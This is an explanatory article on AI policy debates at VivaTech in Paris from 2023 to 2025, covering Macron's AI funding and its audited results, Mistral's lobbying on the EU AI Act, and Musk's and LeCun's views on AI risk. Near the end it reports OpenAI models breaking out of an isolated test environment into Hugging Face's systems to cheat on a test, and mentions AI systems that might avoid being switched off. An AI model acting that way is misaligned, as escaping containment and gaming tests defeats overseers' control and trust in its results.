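# AI debates at VivaTech in Paris, 2023–2025: Macron, Musk, Mensch and European ambition

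## The June 2023 fair: Macron's €500 million and Mensch's question

VivaTech, short for Viva Technology, is a yearly fair for start-ups and technology companies at the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre in Paris. The advertising group Publicis and the newspaper publisher Les Echos founded it in 2016 and run it together. More than 2,000 firms had stands at the seventh edition, in June 2023, according to AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). Campus France's *France bets on artificial intelligence* puts attendance at over 150,000. One visitor wrote in pnote.eu's *AI at the Paris doorstep* (2023) that the exhibitors ranged from Amazon, Google and Meta to the innovation units of old French groups such as LVMH and Total.

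Politicians also attend the fair. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, visits regularly, and from 2023 to 2025 he and his government announced public money for artificial intelligence at the fair and in the days around it. In the same years, French founders argued there against parts of the EU's planned AI law, and guests such as Elon Musk debated how dangerous AI is.

### French strategy and European law before the fair

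France adopted its first national AI strategy in 2018, after a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. The state planned to spend €1.5 billion on it by 2022 but committed less than €1.3 billion, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. Nearly half of the committed money went to research, including four university institutes and a public supercomputer near Paris called Jean Zay. Other parts of the plan did much worse, and the state committed none of the €128 million it had set aside for higher education below the doctorate.

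The government announced a second phase on 8 November 2021, again with €1.5 billion of state money, this time mainly to spread AI through the economy. Most of the money came from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan. The government had not planned for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. ChatGPT appeared a year later, and at the start of 2023 France had only one company working on such models, by the Cour's count.

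Meanwhile the EU was working on the AI Act, a law the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. To become law, it needed the agreement of both the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the elected European Parliament. The Council settled its position in December 2022. The Parliament voted for its own on 14 June 2023, having added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. The vote only allowed three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission to begin, though some news reports treated it as final. Outlook India's *French President Emmanuel Macron Wants To Boost AI* (2023) warned that the rules might take years to apply in full.

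### The exchange of 14 June

Macron took the stage at VivaTech on the day of that vote with four entrepreneurs, who could each ask one question. Arthur Mensch went first. He was the chief executive of Mistral AI, which he had founded about four weeks earlier with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The company had few employees and no product. Mensch had come from Google's DeepMind and the other two from Meta. They planned to build large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and release them openly. That week Mistral announced that it had raised €105 million in a round led by Lightspeed, an American venture capital fund. AFP called the sum a record for a French AI firm.

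The question can hardly have surprised Macron, who had met a small group of AI specialists at the Elysée Palace on 8 June, including Mensch, Yann LeCun of Meta and Joëlle Barral of Google. They discussed the AI Act and France's place in the AI race, according to people who described the private meeting for Bloomberg's *Macron Polishes France's AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023).

On stage, Mensch said that new AI methods would transform productivity at work and needed huge investment in hardware and software, and that Europe should not rely too heavily on its partners for something so important. He then asked, in the English translation given by French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023), how France and Europe planned to create European "champions", home-grown companies able to compete with the largest American and Chinese ones, and how the AI Act could be steered in the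 right direction. He accepted that regulation was necessary, but saw "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation" in the Parliament's discussions.

Macron could act on the first request himself, since he controlled a national investment plan. He had influence over the second but no control, because France was one of 27 governments in the Council and the text that worried Mensch was the Parliament's.

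Macron talked for 16 minutes. He went back to the Villani report and the €1.5 billion, and said France was well placed in continental Europe but a little behind Britain, and that the United States and China were moving much faster than either. "We're going to invest like crazy," he said, according to *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, Vanham and Gordon's (2023) report from the fair for *Fortune*.

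His position on the law was less clear. He praised the European talks as a "good debate" but complained that Europe was regulating too slowly. He also feared that by the time the rules came out "we'll have regulated on presuppositions and knowledge that are almost already obsolete", and he was wary of making them too rigid. These remarks are consistent if he wanted a light law soon. But a law that arrives early has more time to go out of date, and a flexible one gives companies less certainty about what they must do. He did not discuss these drawbacks in the remarks Outlook India quoted.

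Macron's clearest statement to the audience was that the "worst scenario" would be a Europe that invested much less than the Americans and the Chinese and started by regulating. This was close to Mensch's view, but Macron was arguing about spending and the order of steps, and did not address any particular clause of the AI Act. AFP reported that he also urged the EU to pass its rules as soon as possible. France made its detailed objections to the text only later that year.

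Macron also wanted the discussion about rules to include Britain and the United States, and suggested a role for UNESCO and the OECD, two international organisations based in Paris. He said he would raise the subject with Musk when they met that Friday.

### What the €500 million was for

The widely repeated figure was €500 million. AFP reported it as new funding to "create champions" in AI, and anyone who had just listened to Mensch could reasonably have thought the money was for companies like Mistral.

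The €500 million was for universities and engineering schools, according to a government press release published two days after the speech, *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023). It would pay for five to ten "IA-clusters", centres of research and teaching that an international jury would choose by competition. The government aimed to keep at least three French institutions among the world's top 50 in AI and to double the number of highly trained specialists. Start-ups might benefit in time by hiring the graduates or working with the laboratories, but they would not receive any of the money to build products.

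The other AI measures were smaller or had no price attached:

- €40 million for open resources for generative AI, such as training and test data that reflected the French language and European ideas of privacy. Models that their makers released to everyone could also qualify.
- €25 million for IA Booster, a scheme of training and advice for small and medium-sized firms that wanted to adopt AI.
- More public computing power. The state would enlarge Jean Zay within months, and in 2025 a new "exascale" machine, one capable of a billion billion calculations per second, would multiply the available power by about ten.
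- An international contest on general AI, in which the best teams in the world, several French ones included, would run their models through increasingly difficult tasks under controlled conditions for several months.

Macron also announced funding at the fair that had little to do with AI, including €7 billion that institutional investors were to put into technology companies and €200 million for immersive culture and the metaverse.

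The second half of the list mattered more than the headline to a company in Mistral's position. The government itself observed that often only states and the largest companies can buy the machines needed to train a large model. Jean Zay had already been used for one such project, the open language model BLOOM, between 2021 and 2022.

Very little of the €500 million was new. The government's own release placed the whole package within the second phase of November 2021, and the Cour des comptes dates the first announcement of the clusters to that same month. It gives their original allocation as €450 million, so by its figures at most €50 million was added. Only the generative AI measures date from June 2023, which were the open resources, the extension of Jean Zay and a renewed team of engineers to help its users. These three came to €108 million in the final budget. Only the purpose of this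 money was new, because the state found it within France 2030 while cutting the second phase's overall budget by about a third, to €1.055 billion.

### What became of the promises

A week after the speech, Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, asked in the National Assembly when the announced measures would be carried out. According to the record of his question, *Mise en œuvre des mesures annoncées à VivaTech*, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, answered that the AI announcements would take concrete form very soon. The audit court's figures, which run to 30 June 2025, can be used to check his answer.

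| Measure | Announced, June 2023 | Final budget | Paid by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University clusters | €500m | €360m | €61.2m |
| Open data and models | €40m | €58m | €9.0m |
| IA Booster | €25m | €10m | €7.5m |
| Extension of Jean Zay | no sum given | €40m | €39.6m |

Of the €565 million the government had specified, €428 million was kept, and about €78 million had been paid out two years later.

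The clusters account for most of the gap. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which ran the competition, opened it on 15 June 2023, the day after Macron spoke. ANR's *IA Cluster* describes a jury of 16 chaired by Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley and Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing, who had also been at the Elysée meeting. The four institutes from the first phase applied in one round and eight other candidates in a second. The jury rejected three of the eight. Then, with the evaluation almost over, the state cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million and the length of the projects from seven years to five, and the remaining candidates had to revise their plans.

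Spread evenly, €500 million over seven years is about €71 million a year, and €360 million over five is €72 million. The yearly support therefore hardly changed, but the universities lost two years of funding. The shorter period matters because the grants mostly pay for temporary staff. The Cour des comptes doubts that such funding can sustain new degree programmes, which need permanent teachers.

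Macron presented the nine winners at the Elysée on 21 May 2024, on the eve of the next VivaTech. The French Ministry of Culture published amounts ranging from €75 million for the Paris cluster PR[AI]RIE-PSAI to €20 million each for four others, for a total of €360 million. Some press reports gave €400 million, most likely because they included a separate €40 million for research chairs at the clusters. The government first announced that money the same month and later postponed it to the third phase of the strategy. The prime minister did not sign the funding decision until 4 November 2024, almost three years after the first announcement.

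The Cour des comptes blames the delays on the complicated management of France 2030 and on the habit of holding decisions back for political confirmation at annual events such as VivaTech. It also acknowledges that careful selection took some of the time. Companies have contributed far more to the clusters than the 20% co-financing that the competition required. The clusters aim to increase the number of people they train from about 39,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 a year by 2030. The funding agency planned to measure the first results in 2026.

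IA Booster shrank the most. The government had expected it to reach several thousand firms, but some 700 began the paid assessment of their data and possible uses of AI, and about 120 went on to plan a specific project. A further stage, to help firms try out a system, never started for lack of money. The officials who cut the budget in 2023 preferred to invest in French AI start-ups that could become champions, because they thought these would spread the technology faster. Mensch's first question therefore got something of a direct answer in a budget revision, partly at the expense of the firms that were supposed to be customers. In the Cour's judgement, the call for open data and models, which grew to €58 million, also helped French developers of generative AI attract finance. The wider spread of AI through the economy promised for the second phase did not happen. In a written question in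 July 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Valentin, 2026), an opposition deputy was still asking the government for a target-by-target account of both phases.

The supercomputer plans had mixed results. The state committed the money for Jean Zay in December 2023, within six months of the speech, and the upgrade more than tripled the machine's power, from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second). The government kept this promise faster than any of the others. Demand is still more than five times what the machine can supply.

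The exascale computer is at least two years late. In June 2023 its European backers had only just chosen France as the host, and the call for tenders followed in 2024 and 2025, according to the timeline in *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale* (Requena, 2025). They signed the contract in November 2025, the year the machine should have been running. Sources again give two prices. The €354.8 million announced by EuroHPC JU (2025), the EU's supercomputing body, covers purchase, installation and maintenance, while the €554 million given by GENCI, the French agency in charge of the project, is the total investment over five years of operation. The computer, now named Alice Recoque after a French computing pioneer, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). GENCI's *Alice Recoque* specifies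 the end of that year.

The contest seems never to have taken place. In June 2023 the government promised the rules within weeks, but eleven months later the French Ministry of Culture still listed the contest as something to be set up, alongside a programme for evaluating advanced AI. That programme moved forward the same week, when two public bodies, the testing laboratory LNE and the computing institute Inria, signed an agreement on AI evaluation, which LNE's *AI* (2024) describes. The French government's *France 2030* (2025) covers 35 "AI Convergence" challenges whose results officials showed in February 2025, but these belonged to a different scheme, which applied AI to problems in society. The Cour des comptes did not include the contest in its November 2025 list of second-phase schemes.

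## The founders' case against the AI Act and what became of it

Macron had not said which clauses of the AI Act he wanted changed. The next day, 15 June 2023, his digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was more specific on a VivaTech panel about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to choose and control the technology it depends on.

In VivaTech's recording *Digital Sovereignty*, Barrot began by arguing for regulation. He said that companies hesitate to adopt AI in transport or health when nobody knows who is liable for an accident, and that common rules help start-ups sell across Europe. He therefore liked the Council's version of the AI Act, which required developers to document and audit systems for sensitive uses and put no specific constraints on harmless ones such as video games. He thought the Parliament had gone too far by placing the same constraints on generative models whatever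 their final use, and said France would "push back" in the negotiations.

Suppose one company trains a language model and two others pay to use it. A game studio uses it to write lines for characters, and a medical firm uses it to build a tool that helps doctors decide which patients to see first. Under the Council's approach, as Barrot described it, the studio has no special duties, but the medical firm must document its tool and have it audited before any hospital uses it. The Parliament's approach keeps those duties and adds others for the company that trained the model, even if the game studio is its only customer. Mistral would have had these developer duties with its first release.

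Barrot somewhat overstated the Parliament's demands. The Parliament had written a separate list of duties for model developers, shorter than the one for high-risk systems. It included documenting data sources, capabilities, foreseeable risks and test results, according to *Protect the EU AI Act*, a defence of the Parliament's approach by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

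Another panellist, Olivier Sichel of the public investment body Caisse des Dépôts, had signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said he cared less about the pause than about giving elected politicians time to write rules. He too wanted heavy investment and "smart" regulation, so the panel largely agreed on the minister's plan.

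### Is a model like a programming language?

Mensch gave his fullest argument against regulating models in November 2023, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He called a foundation model, then the usual term for a general-purpose model, the "engine" behind an application, and argued that an engine without a use gives the law nothing to regulate. He compared models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, without regulating the language itself. Mensch argued that a language model is also a way to program computers, at a higher level of abstraction than C, and that nothing in its behaviour justifies treating it differently. He concluded that the law should cover only uses. According to TIME's *Mistral AI*, he also opposed limits on developers' freedom to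 share their models.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because anyone who writes malware in C has to know how, while a capable model can supply that knowledge. The Future of Life Institute made this point when it replied that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or weapons. A law about uses still applies to the person who follows the instructions, but usually only after the harm is done.

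The medical firm in the example can guard against some ordinary errors by testing its tool and restricting the questions it answers. But if the model learned from data in which some groups of patients hardly appear, the firm cannot retrain it and may be unable to inspect the data. The Future of Life Institute argued that such flaws carry over into products whatever their makers do. It said the European Digital SME Alliance, on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, had voiced concern about the resulting burden on application developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* warned that rules for applications alone would fall mainly on smaller businesses, while a handful of large companies regulated themselves. These criticisms were awkward for Mensch, who presented his position as the one that helped small European firms.

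Some lawyers offered a rival analogy, comparing foundation models to the network capacity that telecoms companies rent from one another. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes this view, which treats the models as a wholesale component that the law should cover along with the rest of the production chain. The think tank Bruegel took a middle position, arguing that firms need a model developer's documentation to meet their own legal duties, but that it was unnecessary to apply every duty in full to every developer, large or small.

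Mensch was right that the harm from an error depends on the use. An invented fact does little harm in a game but might kill someone in a hospital. This is a good reason to place extra duties on the medical tool, but it does not show that the model's developer should have none. His later remarks also fit poorly with the comparison to C. In May 2026 he told French deputies that new models could find software vulnerabilities and orchestrate cyberattacks, according to the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam.

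### The French, German and Italian paper

By autumn 2023 the Parliament and Spain, which chaired the Council, were working towards a two-tier compromise. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), developers of "high-impact" models would face stricter duties, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. The talks broke down on 9 November. Members of a technical group in the Council opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

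France, Germany and Italy then set out their alternative in a short joint paper, Germany, France and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They started where Mensch did, with the claim that the risks lie in the application of AI rather than in the technology. They did accept that developers should disclose something, under what they called "mandatory self-regulation":

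- Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. It might give the model's size, intended use and the results of bias studies and security tests.
- A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards.
- There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could add them after an observation period, if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and only after a further impact assessment.

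The three governments also rejected the two tiers. A higher tier for the largest models would have spared small developers the heaviest duties, but a company that hopes to build one of those models has less reason to welcome such a tier.

Critics doubted the plan would change anything. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that many developers already published them, based on their own assessments with no outside check. The plan had a larger effect politically. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) reported for *Fortune* that the EU's three biggest economies had thrown the final negotiations into disarray.

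### Cédric O and the charge of undue influence

Much of the criticism in France concerned Cédric O, who had advised Macron on the digital economy and then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing at which he testified.

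O's views had changed. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) recalls. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which about 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. He also wrote an article with Yann LeCun of Meta against over-regulating generative AI, which more than 150 researchers and business people signed, according to The Innovator's *News In Context*.

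France's ethics authority for public officials had barred O for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a narrower lobbying ban, covering his former colleagues in government, and cites reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. O and Mensch both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reports that in December 2023 French senators criticised the government's position on the Act and O's alleged influence on it. Barrot denied the allegations and pointed to the ethics authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest.

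Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and argues that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha played the deciding role against the Parliament's text. It counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha demanded, as the three governments later did, that the law cover applications but not models.

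The order of events does not support the idea that Mistral created the French position. The Council had agreed its text in December 2022, before Mistral existed, and Barrot announced France's opposition to the Parliament's additions the day after the vote. Mistral opened its Brussels lobbying office only that summer, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Company lobbying more plausibly explains why France held out in November, when a compromise was available, and why Germany joined it. Mistral may also have had some influence before June, since O already worked with the company and Mensch had met Macron the week before the fair.

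### The December 2023 deal

The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. It included the two tiers that the three governments had opposed, but set a high threshold for the upper tier.

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on their models the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier, which covers models with "systemic risk". Developers of models in that tier must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

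The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure as six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10^23 calculations, or about a twelfth of the threshold. In early 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model in the world above the threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4.

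A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. But the threshold is based on training compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It also put off the question of how to treat Mistral, whose duties would grow if it succeeded in building much larger models.

Days after the deal, Macron warned in Toulouse that its rules for foundation models could put European companies at a disadvantage against less regulated rivals, according to DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral*. The companies sounded calmer once they had seen the details. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, called it fine. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes both men as evidence that the companies had won.

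In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Mistral had argued for looser rules in the name of European independence, and MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* showed that it was negotiating with Microsoft at the same time. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, though the overlap does not prove that it had. Microsoft's investment was small compared with the hundreds of millions of euros that Mistral had raised elsewhere, but the deal also gave Mistral access to Microsoft's computing power.

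### The 2024 fair

The Parliament had approved the Act by the time VivaTech opened in May 2024, so speakers could discuss a finished text. On 22 May a moderator asked Andrulis how the Act had affected innovation. He answered "Strong negative" with a knowing grin, according to an AFP article carried by Malay Mail.

In VivaTech's recording, *From Regulator to Innovator European AI and Sovereignty*, Andrulis takes a milder position than the phrase suggests. He complained that German companies had spent their best people's energy on compliance while the law was still under negotiation. He said that some drafts had been "truly horrible" but the final one was fine, and that his company had spoken up for it when it seemed likely to fail. He expected the technical standards to take years. His main point was economic, that "you cannot regulate yourself into technological sovereignty."

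The other two panellists disagreed about whether the law had brought clarity. Béatrice Kosowski, president of IBM France, cited a survey of chief executives in which half said the new framework made them more willing to invest in AI. An investor from Lightspeed, which led Mistral's first funding round, said the founders he spoke to still found parts of the Act unclear. Both could be right, since a large company that buys AI wants assurance about its suppliers, while a start-up has to work out what those parts require of it.

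They also understood sovereignty differently. The investor meant a credible European alternative to American suppliers. Kosowski meant a customer's freedom to choose and change suppliers, a definition an American company can satisfy. Andrulis meant the ability to shape the future and take responsibility for it.

Speaking at the fair about AI and the media, Mensch warned of a future in which "US companies are setting the editorial tone of the entire world". At the French Senate that week, he said that building a model involves choosing values and biases, according to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*. This is hard to reconcile with his argument of the previous November. If a model has an editorial tone, unlike the programming language C, its developer has made an important decision before anyone uses it. Mensch's partial answer was that Mistral lets developers adapt its models to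 the values they choose, but that helps only those with the skill and the wish to do so.

The clearest defence of the law came from Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who had helped lead its negotiations. He argued that a democracy that cares about risks to society needs a rulebook because "general principles have not been effectively applied in the past". His argument directly challenged the voluntary codes that France had wanted six months earlier. Albrecht (2024), in *Digesting AI from VivaTech 2024*, also quotes Raffi Krikorian of the Emerson Collective, an American investment and philanthropic organisation, who called the choice between regulation and innovation a false one.

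### From "workable" rules to a delay

By March 2025 Mensch was saying that the Act was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem, though he still thought it premature and too focused on technology (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He was more concerned about Europe's fragmented market and its companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI.

Four months later he signed a letter asking the Commission for a two-year delay to both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the rules for general-purpose models due in August 2025. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group launched at the Paris AI summit that February and led by the American investment firm General Catalyst. AFP initially counted 46 executives as signatories in *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, carried by The Sun (Malaysia), and the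 group's own list has since grown to 58. It includes the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, as well as Maurice Lévy of Publicis, one of VivaTech's founders. Andrulis is not on the list.

Mensch's two statements are less contradictory than they look, because the signatories complained mainly of uncertainty. The guidelines and standards were unfinished, and the code of practice for general-purpose models was late. The Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if such tools were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). It still rejected the request, as ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports.

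The code came out on 10 July, a week after the letter. By the end of the month Mistral had committed to it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the duties the code covers are law, unlike those in the codes that the three governments had proposed in 2023. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, but the European Commission could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

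Talks on an amendment to postpone the Act's high-risk duties broke down in April 2026. Germany's Social Democrats had urged their European colleagues to oppose any weakening of the Act, warning that the changes would leave gaps in protection and suit foreign companies better than European ones, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Negotiators reached a deal in May. It moved most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026), and to August 2028 for systems already covered by EU product safety law. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026.

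The result is nearly the reverse of what Barrot and Mensch had argued for. In the example of the game and the medical tool, the company that trained the model has had legal duties since August 2025. The medical firm can generally wait until 2028 if its tool counts as a medical device, even though everyone agreed that the law should cover its sensitive use. The Commission and Parliament, which had earlier insisted on the timetable, delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, two-thirds of the delay the executives had asked for.

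Mensch kept pressing for simpler rules. In May 2026 he and six other chief executives, including those of Airbus, SAP and Siemens, published an article after meeting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements", according to The Stack. The seven companies have since formed a standing lobby group, and The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports criticism of the group's closeness to policymakers.

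Mensch told the French deputies later that month that "regulation favours the big players". He said that data protection law, the AI Act and copyright law deal with similar topics but require different documents. Mistral had five people working on compliance, which he considered manageable for a company worth €12 billion but much harder for a start-up. Five people are 0.5% of Mistral's 1,000 staff but would be a quarter of a company of 20. Fixed costs therefore weigh more heavily on small firms, though a start-up that only builds on someone else's model would have fewer duties.

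Mistral AI's 2026 white paper makes a narrower complaint than the one of 2023. The company asks the EU for common templates, a clearer definition of the systemic-risk threshold and supervised test environments for developers of general-purpose models. It does not ask for models to be exempt, and it even proposes some new obligations, such as audited environmental reports from AI providers that seek public contracts and have more than €500 million in revenue, and a preference for European suppliers in strategic sectors.

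O, a former minister, testified to the same committee the day after Mensch. He said that regulation would always come too late and that Europe could defend its values only with strong companies of its own. But when the deputies asked what held those companies back, he ranked a lack of money first.

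## Musk's warnings at the fair and the replies to them

Ministers and founders at the fair mostly disagreed about how much regulation European AI companies could bear. Elon Musk worried instead that advanced AI might end in catastrophe for everyone.

Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and had bought Twitter in autumn 2022. According to EM360Tech, the organisers moved his session on 16 June 2023 to the Dôme de Paris, a 4,000-seat hall normally used for musicals. Maurice Lévy of Publicis interviewed him, and people in the audience shouted "we love you Elon". Musk had met Macron earlier that day. His hosts had reason to be friendly, since France, Italy and Spain were all hoping for a Tesla factory, according to an AFP article carried by Malay Mail.

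### The argument of June 2023

Musk called intelligence the advantage humans have over other creatures, and said AI would end that advantage because it would be "way smarter than the smartest human" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He thought the result would most likely be good. He predicted that robots and software would bring "an age of abundance" in which people could have any goods or services they wanted, as Kahn (2023) reported from the fair in *Elon Musk says A.I. will bring ‘an age of abundance’*. But he also thought a catastrophe was possible and that people should try to make it less likely. He concluded that AI needed regulation because anything that puts the public at risk needs a referee, according to *Elon Musk delivers speech at VivaTech*, Video Highlight's summary of the session.

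Musk's optimism is consistent with his warning, because even a small chance of a large enough loss can justify precautions. People insure their houses for the same reason, though most houses never burn down.

Musk did not explain how a very intelligent machine would cause a catastrophe. People might use it as a weapon, or it might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. These dangers call for different precautions, and someone who doubts one danger may accept the other.

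At the fair, Musk recommended "some strong regulation for AI" without saying what the rules should require, AFP noted. The European Parliament had voted for a detailed set of rules two days earlier. *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'* (Seal, 2023) reports that he again supported regulation in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI safety summit, saying that "having a referee is a good thing", though an annoying one. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he supported that specific bill in August 2024.

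At the 2023 fair, Nick Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, described two ways AI regulation could go wrong. It could be "large and dumb", so complex that only the richest companies could cope with it, or "small and dumb", too light to prevent harm. He hoped for "small and smart" regulation. Kahn asked him which of the three would describe an international agency for advanced AI, perhaps modelled on the one for atomic energy. Thompson thought for several seconds and chose "small and smart".

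### The pause letter and xAI

Musk had signed the pause letter of March 2023, which called for companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In Paris he still supported a pause, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk repeats call for artificial intelligence regulation* (2023). But he admitted, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". He had wanted to state his view for the record. A few weeks later he launched his own AI company, xAI.

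Musk may have meant his warning even though he was building AI models himself. He could have been facing what Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that all of them stop but carries on because it expects the others to. A person who believes this can consistently ask for a general halt while building models. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense for a similar reason, because the research would then happen in China.

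xAI does make Musk a less reliable witness. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have held back the leading companies while a newcomer caught up, so the founder of a newcomer had something to gain from it. His interest does not make the danger any smaller or larger, and Hinton, who did not want the pause, shared the fear. Musk joked about his own part in it. He said that he would want to be alive to see an AI apocalypse, "and hopefully not cause it".

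### LeCun: not even a dog

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known reply at the fair two days before Musk's session. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but did not share their fears.

He told a panel on 14 June that systems like ChatGPT had no understanding of the physical world because they had learned only from text. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio, he said that an AI system could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. A nine-month-old baby is surprised by an object that floats in the air, he said, and nobody knew how to build a machine with similar expectations. He argued that AI would not reach even a dog's intelligence until someone did.

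LeCun disagreed with Musk about when machines would become more intelligent than people, but agreed that they one day would. He welcomed the prospect, since everyone would then have a staff of clever assistants. Explaining why he was not afraid of such machines, he said at a press event in Paris on 13 June that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, also reports his comparison of AI with the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because it had not been invented yet, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

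The comparison with jets is a fair answer to anyone who demands a complete safety plan for a machine that does not exist. But engineers learned much about jets from accidents that each destroyed one aircraft, while a catastrophe of the kind Musk described might leave nobody able to try again. "You just don't build it" also assumes that developers will notice the danger in time and that no competitor will go ahead anyway.

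On the panel, LeCun added that "there is no correlation between being smart and wanting to take over". That answers the fear, familiar from science fiction, that machines will want power. Many safety researchers worry instead that a system with an ordinary goal may break rules or avoid being switched off because doing so helps it reach the goal.

LeCun's description of what AI can do dates from 2023. By late 2026 the leading models handle images as well as text, prove long-open mathematical conjectures, and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also control robots, though less reliably than they write code. But LeCun has kept his view. In 2026 he told another Paris audience that language models were almost useless for sensor data and that machines still could not do what a ten-year-old can, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

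He was right to point to a gap between verbal and physical skill, but a model without physical skills can still do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that they did it to cheat on a test. The models did not need any wish to take over the world, and OpenAI learned what they would do only after building them.

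### Attali, Gomez and Sichel

Jacques Attali, a French economist and writer, sat on the same panel as LeCun. He said AI would be terrible if people used it to extract more fossil fuels or make deadlier weapons, and amazing if they used it for health, education and culture. A similar claim, that the danger lies in how people use AI, was later central to Mensch's case against the AI Act. Yet Attali also worried that robots "will turn against us", which would not be a use their owners had chosen. He wanted limits on the technology but did not know who would set them.

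Away from the fair, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the *Financial Times* that week that the pause was "not plausibly implementable", a point Musk more or less conceded. Gomez also called the debate about human extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace".

The fair's programme gave his complaint some support. While Musk spoke in the Dôme, Kahn was moderating a panel on AI-generated misinformation, a danger that already existed. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, described the "liar's dividend": once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can dismiss it as fake. Charlie Beckett of the London School of Economics supported digital watermarks on AI-generated material but warned that they would not solve the problem alone.

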